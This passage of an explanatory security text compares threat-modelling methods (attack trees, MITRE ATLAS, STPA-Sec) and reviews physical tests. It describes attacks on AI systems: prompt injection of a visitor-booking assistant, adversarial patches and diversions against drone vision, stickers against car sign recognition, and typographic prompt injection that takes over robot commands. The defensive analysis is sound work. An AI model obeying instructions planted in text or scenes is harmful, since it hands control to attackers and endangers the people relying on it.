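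Mauw and Oostdijk found when using attack trees in practice that they also needed a way to show defences. *Foundations of attack-defense trees*, by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, provides a formal one. An attack-defence tree has nodes for both the attacker's steps and the defender's measures, and each side can counter the other. An analyst could add "the guard telephones the host" under "get past the guard", and then "the host is an accomplice" under that. An ordinary attack tree would show the phone call only as a lower probability of getting past the guard, and the analyst might never consider the accomplice.

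### Catalogues of techniques

An attack tree contains only the steps that somebody thought of. Schneier advises giving it to another person to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Analysts can also consult catalogues of attacks. These generally distinguish an attacker's immediate aims, called tactics (such as getting initial access), from the ways of achieving them, called techniques (such as following an employee through a door).

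The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, from the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations". Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026, and its section on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026).

ATT&CK includes some attacks on people and AI. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by the security-testing company Cymulate, lists social engineering among the techniques added in version 19. A Japanese news article, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), reports that version 20 added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents. But ATT&CK has little on doors, guards and loading bays. Because it relies on observed attacks, it also usually lacks a technique until somebody has used it and a victim or investigator has noticed.

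MITRE has a separate catalogue for AI called ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, justify it on the grounds that traditional security models don't fully capture the attack paths AI introduces. Version 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on. ATLAS counts access to the physical environment where a system collects its data as a form of access to the model, so a stranger standing in front of the gate camera has access to the model in this sense.

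ATLAS is growing quickly, and MITRE now updates it monthly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for September 2025. The training company EC-Council later counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. Comparisons between catalogues also go out of date. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "defense evasion" tactic into "stealth" and "defense impairment" (*Updates*, 2026). ATLAS 2026.07 still has the old tactic, linked to the ATT&CK number that now belongs to stealth.

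Each ATLAS technique has a label for the strength of the evidence that it works. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown it works in a research or academic setting, while "demonstrated" and "realized" indicate stronger evidence. The labels don't measure difficulty, so a team should not turn them into probabilities. For example, ATLAS gives its lowest label, "feasible", to searching journals and conference proceedings for information about a target's AI, even though this is easy to do.

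ATLAS doesn't cover the guard or the doors. For those there is PACT, the Physical Access & Control Taxonomy, a community project meant for use alongside ATT&CK. It has twelve tactics:

- reconnaissance
- resource development
- initial access
- persistence
- privilege escalation
- credential access
- lateral movement
- stealth
- defence impairment
- collection
- exfiltration
- impact

PACT takes its tactic names from ATT&CK, but the techniques under them are physical or social. Persistence includes hiding on the premises, and lateral movement includes using the stairs. Social engineering appears under five of the twelve tactics. PACT leaves out ATT&CK's tactics of execution, discovery, and command and control, which mostly concern software. It includes disabling a camera and blocking its view, but it has no technique for making a face-recognition camera accept the wrong person.

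The three catalogues together are of limited use against the accomplice who adds a photograph to the staff database, because he would be using his normal access. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) keeps a separate knowledge base on insider threats. According to CTID, many insider attacks consist of steps that each look harmless, such as compressing files.

Catalogues also mostly list steps, so an analyst still has to connect them into paths. MITRE CTID (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. It matched attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. A chokepoint is a good place for a countermeasure because blocking it can close several paths.

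### The office entrance with numbers

Suppose an attacker wants to copy the files on the company's servers. For simplicity, assume the same face-recognition model controls both the gate and the server-room door. All the numbers below are invented.

| Path | Step | Cost | Chance of success | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Network | Break into the servers from outside | 40,000 | 0.3 | ATT&CK |
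| B. Disguise | Obtain a photograph of an employee | 500 | 0.9 | PACT |
| | Prepare a disguise that the model accepts | 9,500 | 0.4 | ATLAS |
| C. Booking | Get a false booking through the AI assistant | 1,000 | 0.5 | ATLAS |
| | Get past the guard as a visitor | 200 | 0.7 | PACT |
| | Follow an employee into the server room | 0 | 0.6 | PACT |

Each path is an AND node, so its cost is the sum of its steps' costs and its probability of success is the product of their probabilities. For the booking path, the cost is 1,000 + 200 + 0 = 1,200 and the probability is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21. The root is an OR node. Its lowest cost is 1,200 and its highest probability is 0.36, but no attacker can get both, because the cost comes from the booking path and the probability comes from the disguise path.

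An analyst can compare attack paths by dividing the cost of one try by its probability of success. If each try succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average, so the result is the expected cost of one success.

| Path | Cost of a try | Chance of success | Cost per expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Network | 40,000 | 0.30 | about 133,000 |
| B. Disguise | 10,000 | 0.36 | about 27,800 |
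| C. Booking | 1,200 | 0.21 | about 5,700 |

The booking path has the lowest chance of success per try but is by far the cheapest way to succeed. An attacker with 10,000 to spend could pay for one disguise, with a 36 per cent chance of success, or for eight false bookings, with about an 85 per cent chance that at least one works. An attacker who can try only once and doesn't care about money would choose the disguise.

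Analysts have to calculate cost per success for whole paths. Suppose an attacker can do a step for 1 with a 0.5 chance of success, or for 10 with certainty. On its own, the first option costs 2 per success and the second costs 10. If the next step costs 100 and always works, the whole path costs 202 per success with the first option and 110 with the second. An analyst who kept only the first option while working up the tree would discard the better path.

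Suppose the company tells the guard to telephone the host before he hands over a badge, and this cuts a stranger's chance of getting past him from 0.7 to 0.1. The booking path's chance of success falls to 0.03, and its cost per success rises to 40,000. The disguise is now the cheapest path, at 27,800 per success.

The phone call therefore raises the lowest cost of a successful attack almost fivefold. A perfect guard would add no further protection against this attacker, because he would already have switched to the disguise, which doesn't involve the guard. The company should probably look at the camera next, or put a different kind of lock on the server room. If it had measured only the booking path, it would have thought the improvement was sevenfold.

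### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the attacker pays the full cost of a path on every try, and that he can retry without any other penalty.

It is unrealistic to assume that the attacker pays the full cost of every attempt, because he would not spend 200 on the guard after his booking had failed. If he stops at the first failure, the booking path costs about 5,200 per success and the disguise about 25,100 before the company introduces the phone call. Afterwards, the booking path costs about 36,700. Both before and after the change, the two paths rank in the same order as they do under the full-cost assumption.

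Free retries matter much more. Suppose that every failure at the guard's desk or at a door gets the attacker caught, which he counts as a loss of L, while a failed email booking or network attack carries no such loss. Before the phone call, the booking path then costs about 5,700 + 1.38L per success and the disguise about 27,800 + 1.5L, while the network path stays at 133,000. If L is more than about 92,000, the network path, which was the most expensive in the table, becomes the best one. It could therefore rank first for an intelligence service that fears exposure and last for a burglar who doesn't much mind being caught.

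### Where the numbers mislead

Most of the inputs to such a calculation are guesses, and small differences in them can change the ranking. After the company introduces the phone call, the disguise is cheapest only if the guard lets fewer than about 14 per cent of strangers through. At 15 per cent, the booking path would still be cheapest. Probably nobody could guess the rate that precisely, although experiments on deception give a rough range. A team can try high and low values for each step and see whether the ranking changes.

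Costs vary between attackers too. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, from a book on server security, has a tree whose costs assume that the attacker hires other people for each task. The book notes that a skilled attacker's costs might be very different, and that time estimates might then be more useful. In the office example, the network path might take a skilled attacker only a few weekends.

Multiplying the chances of each step as if they were independent gives the wrong result when the steps share a cause. The disguise has to work at the gate and again at the server room. If an analyst gave it a 0.4 chance at each door and multiplied, the result would be 0.16. But both doors use the same model, so a disguise that opens one will probably open the other, and the real figure is closer to 0.4. Multiplying is correct if the figure for each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the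 0.7 for the guard should be his chance of admitting someone whose name is already on the list.

Retries can also share a cause. The 0.5 for the assistant could mean that each message has a 50 per cent chance of working, or that the analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is vulnerable, in which case every message works or none does. The chance that at least one of eight attempts at the original booking path succeeds is about 85 per cent on the first reading and about 49 per cent on the second. Both readings give 0.21 for a single attempt, so the table doesn't show which one is meant.

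The numbers also don't account for people learning. A guard who has just turned away a false visitor will probably check the next visitor more carefully. An attacker who hears about the phone call may drop the booking path before spending anything on it, or recruit an employee to act as the host. Schneier expects values to change over time and recommends recalculating them, but a fixed probability is still a poor description of a guard who remembers earlier visitors.

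Omissions can cause the most serious errors, and the direction of the error depends on what is missing. If the analyst leaves out a step that the attacker needs, the path looks easier than it is. If the analyst leaves out a whole path, the system looks at least as secure as it is, and possibly much more secure, because an additional path can never raise the minimum cost of an attack or lower the maximum probability of success.

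The office table has no path through the loading bay. Suppose a stranger could walk in there half the time by spending 50 on overalls, and then follow an employee into the server room with the same 0.6 chance as before. That path would succeed 30 per cent of the time and cost about 170 per success, far less than any path in the table. PACT's techniques include service routes and unrestricted openings, so a team that went through the catalogue might have found it.

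## Starting from the losses to be prevented

A team using STPA-Sec starts by agreeing on the losses it has to prevent, whereas attack trees and catalogues start from attacks. The team then works out what conditions would lead to those losses and looks for the decisions that could bring those conditions about. It considers attackers only in the last step.

William Young created STPA-Sec from a safety method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats accidents as control problems, in which someone or something gives a wrong command or a right command has no effect. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps and marks where an analyst concerned with security must also ask what an adversary could do.

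### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that is unacceptable to somebody with a stake in the system. The list for the office entrance might be short:

- L-1: An outsider obtains the files on the servers.
- L-2: The servers stop working.
- L-3: Somebody is injured.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and it should be something the system's designers or operators can control. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Its engineers can't control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. At the entrance, the hazards might be:

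- H-1: A person without permission can reach the servers [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: The server room is too hot [L-2].
- H-3: People can't leave the building quickly [L-3].

The brackets show which losses each hazard could cause. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, so H-1 becomes "only people with permission can reach the servers". This can conflict with the constraint from H-3, because a gate that stays shut during a fire keeps strangers out but also traps staff inside. Whoever decides what the gate does when the network is down has to consider both constraints.

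Leveson and Thomas recommend at most seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. "The gate fails" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it belongs in a later step. Leaving components out stops the team from deciding too early that the problem is the gate. The constraint on reaching the servers covers the loading bay even if the team has forgotten about it.

### The control structure

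The team then draws a control structure, a diagram showing each controller, the control actions it sends down to whatever it controls, and the feedback it receives in return. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Each controller also has a process model, which is its beliefs or stored information about the current situation. A person's process model is usually called a mental model.

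A first version for the entrance might contain these controllers:

| Controller | Control action | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Security manager | Sets the rules for the guard and the assistant | Incident reports |
| AI assistant | Adds a name to the visitor list | Mail from staff and outsiders |
| Guard | Hands over a badge | The visitor list and the visitor's story |
| Gate computer | Opens the gate | The camera picture and the staff photographs |

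The table does not include the employee the visitor came to see. The assistant and the guard may not hear from that employee before the visitor gets a badge. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can be enough to expose such flaws, including controllers that lack the feedback they need to choose a safe action.

The AI assistant fits into this diagram more easily than into Portunes, where data can't give a task to a person, because here software and people can direct each other. Whether the assistant commands the guard or only informs him is debatable, but Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two usually makes little difference. If the analyst treats the list as information, the false booking will turn up later as a case of bad information. A control structure also allows for instructions not being followed, which suits an assistant that follows its instructions most of the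 time.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context is essential because handing over badges is the guard's job. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which an action can be unsafe, shown here for the badge:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving it causes a hazard | The guard refuses a badge to the engineer while the server room is overheating [H-2] |
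| Giving it causes a hazard | The guard hands a badge to a person whom no employee expects [H-1] |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The guard hands over the badge before he telephones the host [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | The badge still works after the visit has ended [H-1] |

A search for ways an attacker could get in would probably miss the overheating case, because the guard causes the loss by keeping the engineer out. An attacker who wants the servers off could exploit this by getting the engineer's name removed from the list.

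The analyst keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. For example, giving a stranger a badge is still unsafe when the server room has a lock, since the door may be open that day. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, which seems even more appropriate for security than for safety, because an attacker can wait for bad weather and then break a sensor, while in an accident the two coincide by chance.

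According to Leveson and Thomas, the four types are provably complete, but that claim does not cover the contexts, which the analyst still has to think of. A team could fill in the table without considering that an engineer might be urgently needed.

### Accidental and hostile scenarios

In the last step, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen. The controller may have failed, followed a bad rule, received a bad command from another controller, or had a false picture of the situation. The team also looks for cases where the controller gives the right command but it has no effect or the wrong effect.

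In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft lands but its automatic brake controller doesn't apply the brakes, because the controller's process model still shows the aircraft in the air. This may happen because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly, or because a sensor has failed. For security, the analyst also asks how an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read the information. An attacker might send a false wheel speed or cut the power to the sensors.

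The false booking works similarly, since the guard relies on an incorrect list. The assistant may have confused two visitors, or the stranger's mail may have contained a prompt injection. A phone call to the host would help in both cases.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) argues more generally that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent. This is a good reason to analyse the two together, but a fix that works against accidents may be weaker against an attacker. For example, the phone call would catch nearly every honest mix-up, but not an attacker with an accomplice on the staff.

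### Compared with a list of weaknesses

Analysing a system one component at a time, as in STRIDE per element, works when components behave the same way together as they do alone and interact in simple ways. Leveson and Thomas describe a case from the coast of Washington state where neither was true. A car-rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When ferries carried the cars, the device disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

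Nothing in the cars had failed, and the security device had worked as designed. Somebody listing the car's weaknesses would probably not have thought of the ferry, but somebody who started from the hazard "cars can't leave the ferry" would at least have had a reason to ask what could immobilise them.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older safety methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed the method, and their handbook gives few details of the comparisons. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a paper on using language models for such analyses, describes STPA as labour-intensive and says its cost is what limits wider use.

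STPA's control structures don't usually show physical proximity, so the diagram of the entrance wouldn't show that the loading bay leads to the corridor. A team still needs a floor plan to find every way into the server room before it can ask who controls each one. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. The team can rank its findings by how serious the losses are, but it needs something like the cost calculation for attack trees to judge which path an attacker would try first.

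### The drone wargame

Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested STPA-Sec in a wargame between a defending blue team and an attacking red team, partly in response to the complaint that AI red teams attack only the model. The system was an imaginary swarm of drones guarding a base's perimeter, supervised by one human operator.

The operator tells an AI agent what he wants, and the agent sends mission commands to the drones through a tool server, which connects the agent to other software. A vision model processes the sensor data and reports what it detects. The operator receives status reports and alerts, so he depends on the software to warn him when somebody is approaching.

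Blue used ordinary STPA-Sec. Red didn't know how Blue had built the system, so it couldn't draw the real control structure. Instead it used a design method by Poh to work out what any such system would have to do:

- decide on a mission plan
- avoid obstacles and other aircraft
- turn the plan into actions
- keep the drone stable and on its route
- recognise and remember anything worth reporting

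All five responsibilities existed in Blue's system. Red then looked for unsafe control actions, prioritised attacks that would work on many possible designs, and listed the reconnaissance it would need. An outsider can apparently do a useful part of this analysis, although the purpose of a surveillance drone is easier to guess than that of most software.

Both teams named the same four losses, but in different orders. The blue team listed life and injury first, then equipment, the mission of defending the base, and sensitive information. The red team listed information first, then the mission, life and equipment. If the order reflects priorities, a defender who spends the whole budget on the losses at the top of their own list may neglect what the attacker wants most.

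The teams also found mostly the same hazards, such as drones flying too close to objects or falling into an adversary's hands. Blue did not list a drone becoming uncontrollable, which is surprising because the method is built around control. This omission suggests that a second team is useful even when listing hazards.

Red proposed 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to Blue's system, and Blue had failed to anticipate 11 of the 21. Ten succeeded at least partly, three of them apparently in full. They ranged from jamming radio signals and draining batteries to overwhelming the operator with alerts. Only about a quarter of the attacks that Walsh and colleagues list by name act directly on an AI model, for example through text placed where a drone will see it.

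### Three ways to miss an intruder

Walsh and colleagues describe three of the attacks in more detail. All three are meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert even though an unidentified person is present.

In one scenario, the attackers dress as friendly forces, because a drone at a friendly base must not raise an alarm about its own side. The attack fails because Blue identifies friendly forces by AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read, rather than by their uniforms. The tags would need protection, since an attacker who obtained one might get past the check.

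Another scenario uses adversarial patches, printed patterns that make a vision model miss the person wearing them. Blue considered training the model on such patterns and processing images before the model receives them. Walsh and colleagues don't settle whether these defences would work, and conclude that somebody has to test them in practice. That seems right, because a discussion can't establish how well a particular model resists a particular pattern.

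The remaining attack exploits a useful feature of the drone, which automatically leaves its planned route to investigate anything ambiguous. The attackers create something ambiguous away from the real threat. The attack doesn't require the vision model to make a mistake, because the drone is behaving as designed. Blue had no mitigation, and Walsh and colleagues count the attack as a success.

Blue missed this interaction despite using STPA-Sec, which is supposed to reveal interactions of this kind. Blue had probably already listed the missing alert as an unsafe control action. If so, the difficulty was in thinking of scenarios that could cause it. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) proposes a more structured way to develop such scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and to make the results depend less on the analyst.

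### How much the wargame proves

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate attacks. The blue team anticipated ten of the 21 attacks, but no other blue team analysed the drones with STRIDE or an attack tree, so we cannot tell whether ten is a good result. Walsh and colleagues also conclude that the method gives red teams a more complete view of the system, but no other red team worked without it for comparison.

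The published counts also don't show whether anticipating an attack helped Blue stop it. Blue failed to anticipate 11 attacks, and ten attacks at least partly succeeded. These add up to 21, so Blue may have anticipated all of the successful attacks or none of them. Walsh and colleagues don't report the overlap, though it would have been one of the most useful results of the exercise.

The outcomes are judgements about hypothetical attacks, and a real trial could change them in either direction. When one drone leaves its route, a neighbouring drone may cover the gap, or the operator may notice. Red seems to have considered this, since its list also includes drawing away two drones at once. There was only one scenario, and the results come from a slide presentation rather than a reviewed paper. The count of 21 also excludes any attack that neither team thought of, and because both teams used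 versions of the same method, they may well have missed the same attacks.

The wargame is more convincing as a way to decide what to test. In it, Blue had a plausible answer to the disguise, but the patch needs an experiment and the diversion needs a design change. A team with money for only one field test could reasonably test the patch.

### Data centres and combat aircraft

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies STPA-Sec to a quite different AI system, a planned AI data centre that could withstand an attack by a state. It starts with goals and losses, then removes every process step and feature that the centre could do without. The resulting design works intermittently, tolerates delays, runs fixed software on special-purpose equipment without networking, restricts what can physically enter, and has very few people on site.

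This design removes employees whom an attacker could deceive and network connections an attacker could use, where another team might have tried to guard them. The resulting data centre would be useless for an ordinary online service, and the approach would not suit the office entrance, which has to admit visitors. Comer and Young say that agreeing on strategy in this way took two days instead of two months, but they present the design without testing it against attackers.

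*A STORM-AI Primer with an Operationally Representative Example* (Chin, Clark and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA-Sec with formal proofs for a fictitious AI-enabled combat aircraft. It uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the aircraft's security properties. Such a proof can establish that the rules never authorise a forbidden command, but it can establish that a vision model has correctly identified a target only if somebody has first described the model's behaviour accurately enough to reason about it.

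Some applications of STPA concern AI systems that advise people instead of acting. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (2025) covers risks from misaligned recommendations, poor feedback and ambiguous interfaces. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety-analysis tool and treats the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. A team that uses a language model to draft its threat model also has to secure the drafting tool.

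### Who does the analysis

The quality of an STPA-Sec analysis depends heavily on the people doing it. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe their audit of a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented, but the project was not producing the expected results. The auditors compared its work with an industry standard for STPA and scored 57 of the 70 items zero, meaning the team had not addressed them. No item received full marks.

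Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and an implementation plan. Both have a stake in this explanation, since Thomas co-developed STPA and Young created STPA-Sec. Also, the standard only appeared in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start. Still, when a team skips most of a method's steps, its results are little evidence of whether the method works.

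They contrast this project with one in which the US Air Force applied STPA before a flight test of an AI-flown aircraft. That work included training and a facilitator, and took one to two weeks. An organisation without access to trainers or a facilitator might get more from a simpler method that its staff can carry out properly.

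## Physical access to premises, sensors and hardware

The cost table for the office entrance lists a stranger's chance of following an employee into the server room as 0.6. That number is a guess, but researchers and professional testers have tried similar attacks on real buildings, cars and servers.

How close an attacker has to get depends on the attack. A thief has to enter the building. An attacker can mislead a camera by changing what is in front of it, often from a public street. Reading a server's memory can require opening the machine, although an attacker can cause some hardware faults from an ordinary user account.

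### Into the building and out again

A physical penetration test usually starts outside the building. In an account published by the security company Rapid7 (2018), a tester began by watching a client's staff arrive for work, noting what they wore, what their badges looked like and where they entered. Such details help a tester pass for an employee and prepare a cover story that fits the site.

In a Rapid7 (2023) test at a pharmaceutical company, a tester without a badge followed an employee through the entrance and reached several more floors the same way. The network socket in an empty meeting room accepted any device, so the tester plugged in a laptop and began intercepting traffic from other computers. The badge system did little to slow the tester because it relied on staff not letting strangers follow them through doors. Checking which devices could join the network would have helped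 even after the tester was inside.

Compact, a Dutch professional magazine, describes combined tests in which a team has to enter a building, break into internal systems and leave with confidential information without being caught. It notes that a tester who deceives people usually gets one chance, whereas someone attacking a computer system can try several times. The tester therefore needs a story ready for anyone who asks what he is doing there.

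NetSPI's *Not Your Average Bug Bounty* describes a 2021 on-site test in which, according to its subtitle, an email, a shirt and a sticker compromised a high-security data centre. NetSPI and Rapid7 both sell such tests and choose which stories to publish, so their accounts show what can happen but give little indication of how often it does.

### The Twente laptop thefts

Dimkov, who developed Portunes with Pieters and Hartel, also organised break-in tests at Dutch universities, which did produce quantitative results. *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* (Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues, 2010) proposes two ways to run a test in which the tester may deceive staff. Both are meant to limit the harm to employees, since a badly run test can upset people, invade their privacy, damage their trust in the organisation and lead to lawsuits. *Physical Penetration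 Testing* (Dimkov and Pieters, 2011) adds that safety is also a concern, because the tester enters restricted places in person.

The environment-focused method tests the surroundings of an object such as a laptop. The custodian, who is responsible for the object, knows about the test. infySEC's *Penetration Testing*, a page on a security firm's website that appears to reproduce part of the paper, lists four roles:

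- The security officer sets the goal, the scope and the rules of engagement.
- The custodian sets up the test and monitors it.
- The tester tries to take a marked object without getting caught.
- Other employees have none of these roles and should behave normally.

The tester deceives only the other employees. The scope defines which places he may enter and which procedures he may abuse, such as the one for issuing a new password. The rules specify, for example, whether he may force a door. This method suits a test of how well the other employees protect the chief executive's laptop.

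The custodian-focused method also tests the custodian, who therefore can't know about the test. The laptop thefts seem to have used this method. According to *Stealing for science* (2012), a University of Twente press release, Dimkov lent laptops to 30 randomly chosen staff members and pretended to be running a user survey. He asked them to keep the laptop chained to the desk, lock the door when they left the room and protect the laptop with a password. Students then tried to steal the laptops. The university's security staff knew in advance, so that no student would be jailed.

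The students made 60 attempts and succeeded in 30. Some found doors that staff had forgotten to lock. Others posed as technicians or used a made-up story to persuade a cleaner or caretaker to open a door. Some claimed they had left their own laptop in a supervisor's office and urgently needed it for an assignment.

If the 60 attempts were independent, 30 successes would put the true success rate between roughly 37 and 63 per cent. The attempts probably weren't independent, because the students may have returned to the same offices. Thirty thefts from thirty people may even mean that every laptop was eventually stolen, in which case the 50 per cent success rate per attempt understates how vulnerable the offices were.

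The rate also doesn't transfer directly to the office entrance. A student with a story about an assignment is believable at a university, but a stranger in an office would need a different story. The students also risked much less than a thief would, since security knew about them and they earned course credits for the work. Real thieves might try less often or prepare better.

*Laptop theft* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2010) compared such tests with records of actual thefts at two universities. It found that surveillance cameras and access control played a limited role and that employees' security awareness mattered most. Dimkov's thesis eventually drew on two years of theft records and more than 30 tests over three years.

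Cameras probably did little because they can record a theft without preventing it. Access control may have performed poorly partly because hundreds of outsiders walk through a university every day. Self-locking doors are another possible remedy besides awareness. They would have stopped the students who relied on staff forgetting to lock doors, but not those who got help from a caretaker. Cleaners and caretakers are easy to leave off a map of who can enter each room, although they often have keys to every room.

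### From a changed scene to a wrong action

An attacker can target a sensor without entering the building or vehicle that contains it. For example, they might put a sticker on a stop sign to fool a car's traffic-sign system. The car's camera takes a rapid series of pictures, and a model detects signs in each one. Other software combines the results and determines what to show the driver or, in some cars, how the car should react. The sticker causes harm only if its effect lasts through all of these stages and the driver doesn't notice the sign either.

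Stickers and posters are the most common tools because they are cheap and stay in place after the attacker leaves. Researchers have also used infrared laser reflections against sign recognition (cited in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Others have sent false signals to radar and to lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

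Most early results come from the laboratory. From 2017 onwards, researchers published attacks that hid real traffic signs from a model or made it detect false ones. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, but physical tests on such systems were rare and usually involved a single car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large test of commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, and rebuilt three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign. Because manufacturers keep their software secret, the attacker has to design the stickers on a public model and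 hope that they also work on the one in the car, which researchers call a transfer attack.

Wang and colleagues used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign in their tests. They tested 30 combinations of three attacks, two public models and five pairings of car and sign, running each combination three times. The attack never worked in 28 of the combinations. It worked every time in the other two, which both used the stop sign and the same car.

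| Attack | Success on the model used to design it | Success on other laboratory models | Success on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 60.5% | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB (2019) | 84.5% | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE (2022) | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0% |

The first column comes from the rebuilt attacks and the second from the original papers. On average, success fell from 51.6 per cent on other laboratory models to 6.67 per cent on the cars. The ranking of the attacks also changed. FTE was by far the strongest in the laboratory and had worked on one unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four of these cars. A manufacturer that tested its car only with the attack that scored best in the laboratory could have concluded that its stop-sign detection was safe, which would have been wrong in one case.

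### Why stickers failed on most cars

Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason is a design they call spatial memorization. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car passes that position. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present.

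An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the system could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each one independently with probability p, hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ and a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten moments, a sticker that has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, while a false sign that has only a 10 per cent chance of working at each moment succeeds about 65 per cent of the time.

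Successive pictures of the same sign are not really independent, so these figures are only an illustration. But Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with more careful measures. The success rates of some attacks fall from a published 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

The road tests are weaker evidence for this explanation. The one car without the memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the only car on which any attack succeeded has it. Differences between the manufacturers' models and the public ones probably matter at least as much as the memory.

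The tests may also have understated the danger. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph, taking about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. A faster car has less time to detect the sign even once, so hiding it might be easier on a real road. However, an attack counted as successful when the car failed to display the sign, and an attentive driver would still have stopped.

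The stranger at the office gate, like someone showing a car a false sign, wants the model to detect something that isn't there. If the gate opens at the first matching picture, he can stand in front of it and move his head until one matches. The company could require several matches in a row and have the gate call the guard after a few failures. This would annoy some employees when poor light on dark mornings causes failed matches, but a disguise that works only occasionally would become nearly useless.

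### Written words and robots

Some newer robots use vision-language models, which process images and text together. An operator can instruct such a robot in ordinary language, and the model interprets the camera image in light of the instruction. These models can also read words in the image. This allows an attack that *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) calls typographic prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that somebody has written into the scene.

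CHAI, an attack on robots by Burbano and colleagues, uses text in the scene to take over the commands that determine what the robot does next, according to *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026). *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies typographic attacks on household robots that handle objects.

The slowdown paper examines a different effect, in which certain text in the scene makes the model reason for much longer than it needs to and delays the robot. The model's answer may still be correct, so a laboratory that scores only accuracy would miss the problem. Under STPA, a late command would still be an unsafe control action if, say, the robot was supposed to stop for a person.

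Attacks that use written words probably carry over to products better than attacks that use stickers. A sticker's printed pattern exploits details of one model's calculations, and the traffic-sign study shows how easily that fails on another model. Written words exploit the ability to read, which vision-language models are supposed to have. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that the weakness is systemic because visible characters disproportionately influence these models' reasoning. If so, one sign could threaten many different robots.

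The model still has to be able to read the words. *Reading Between the Pixels* varies the size of the lettering and adds rotation, blur, noise and low contrast, much as distance and bad light would. People can usually see readable text too, and might take it down. The SceneTAP method reduces this risk by generating text whose font, style and placement suit the surroundings, and it still works after the words are printed and photographed.

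A delivery robot can't ignore all writing, because it has to read door numbers. A safer design limits what the model's output can make the robot do. For instance, a separate distance sensor could stop the robot before a collision, regardless of any sign on the wall. This wouldn't prevent the robot from delivering a parcel to the wrong room.

### Reading a server's memory

Companies that run AI models on rented servers have to consider attacks by anyone with physical access to the machines. Confidential computing is meant to reduce this risk. The processor keeps a customer's program and data in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts what it writes to memory. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that the customer's program is running under this protection. The customer checks the signature before sending anything secret, and in theory doesn't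 have to trust the owner of the machine.

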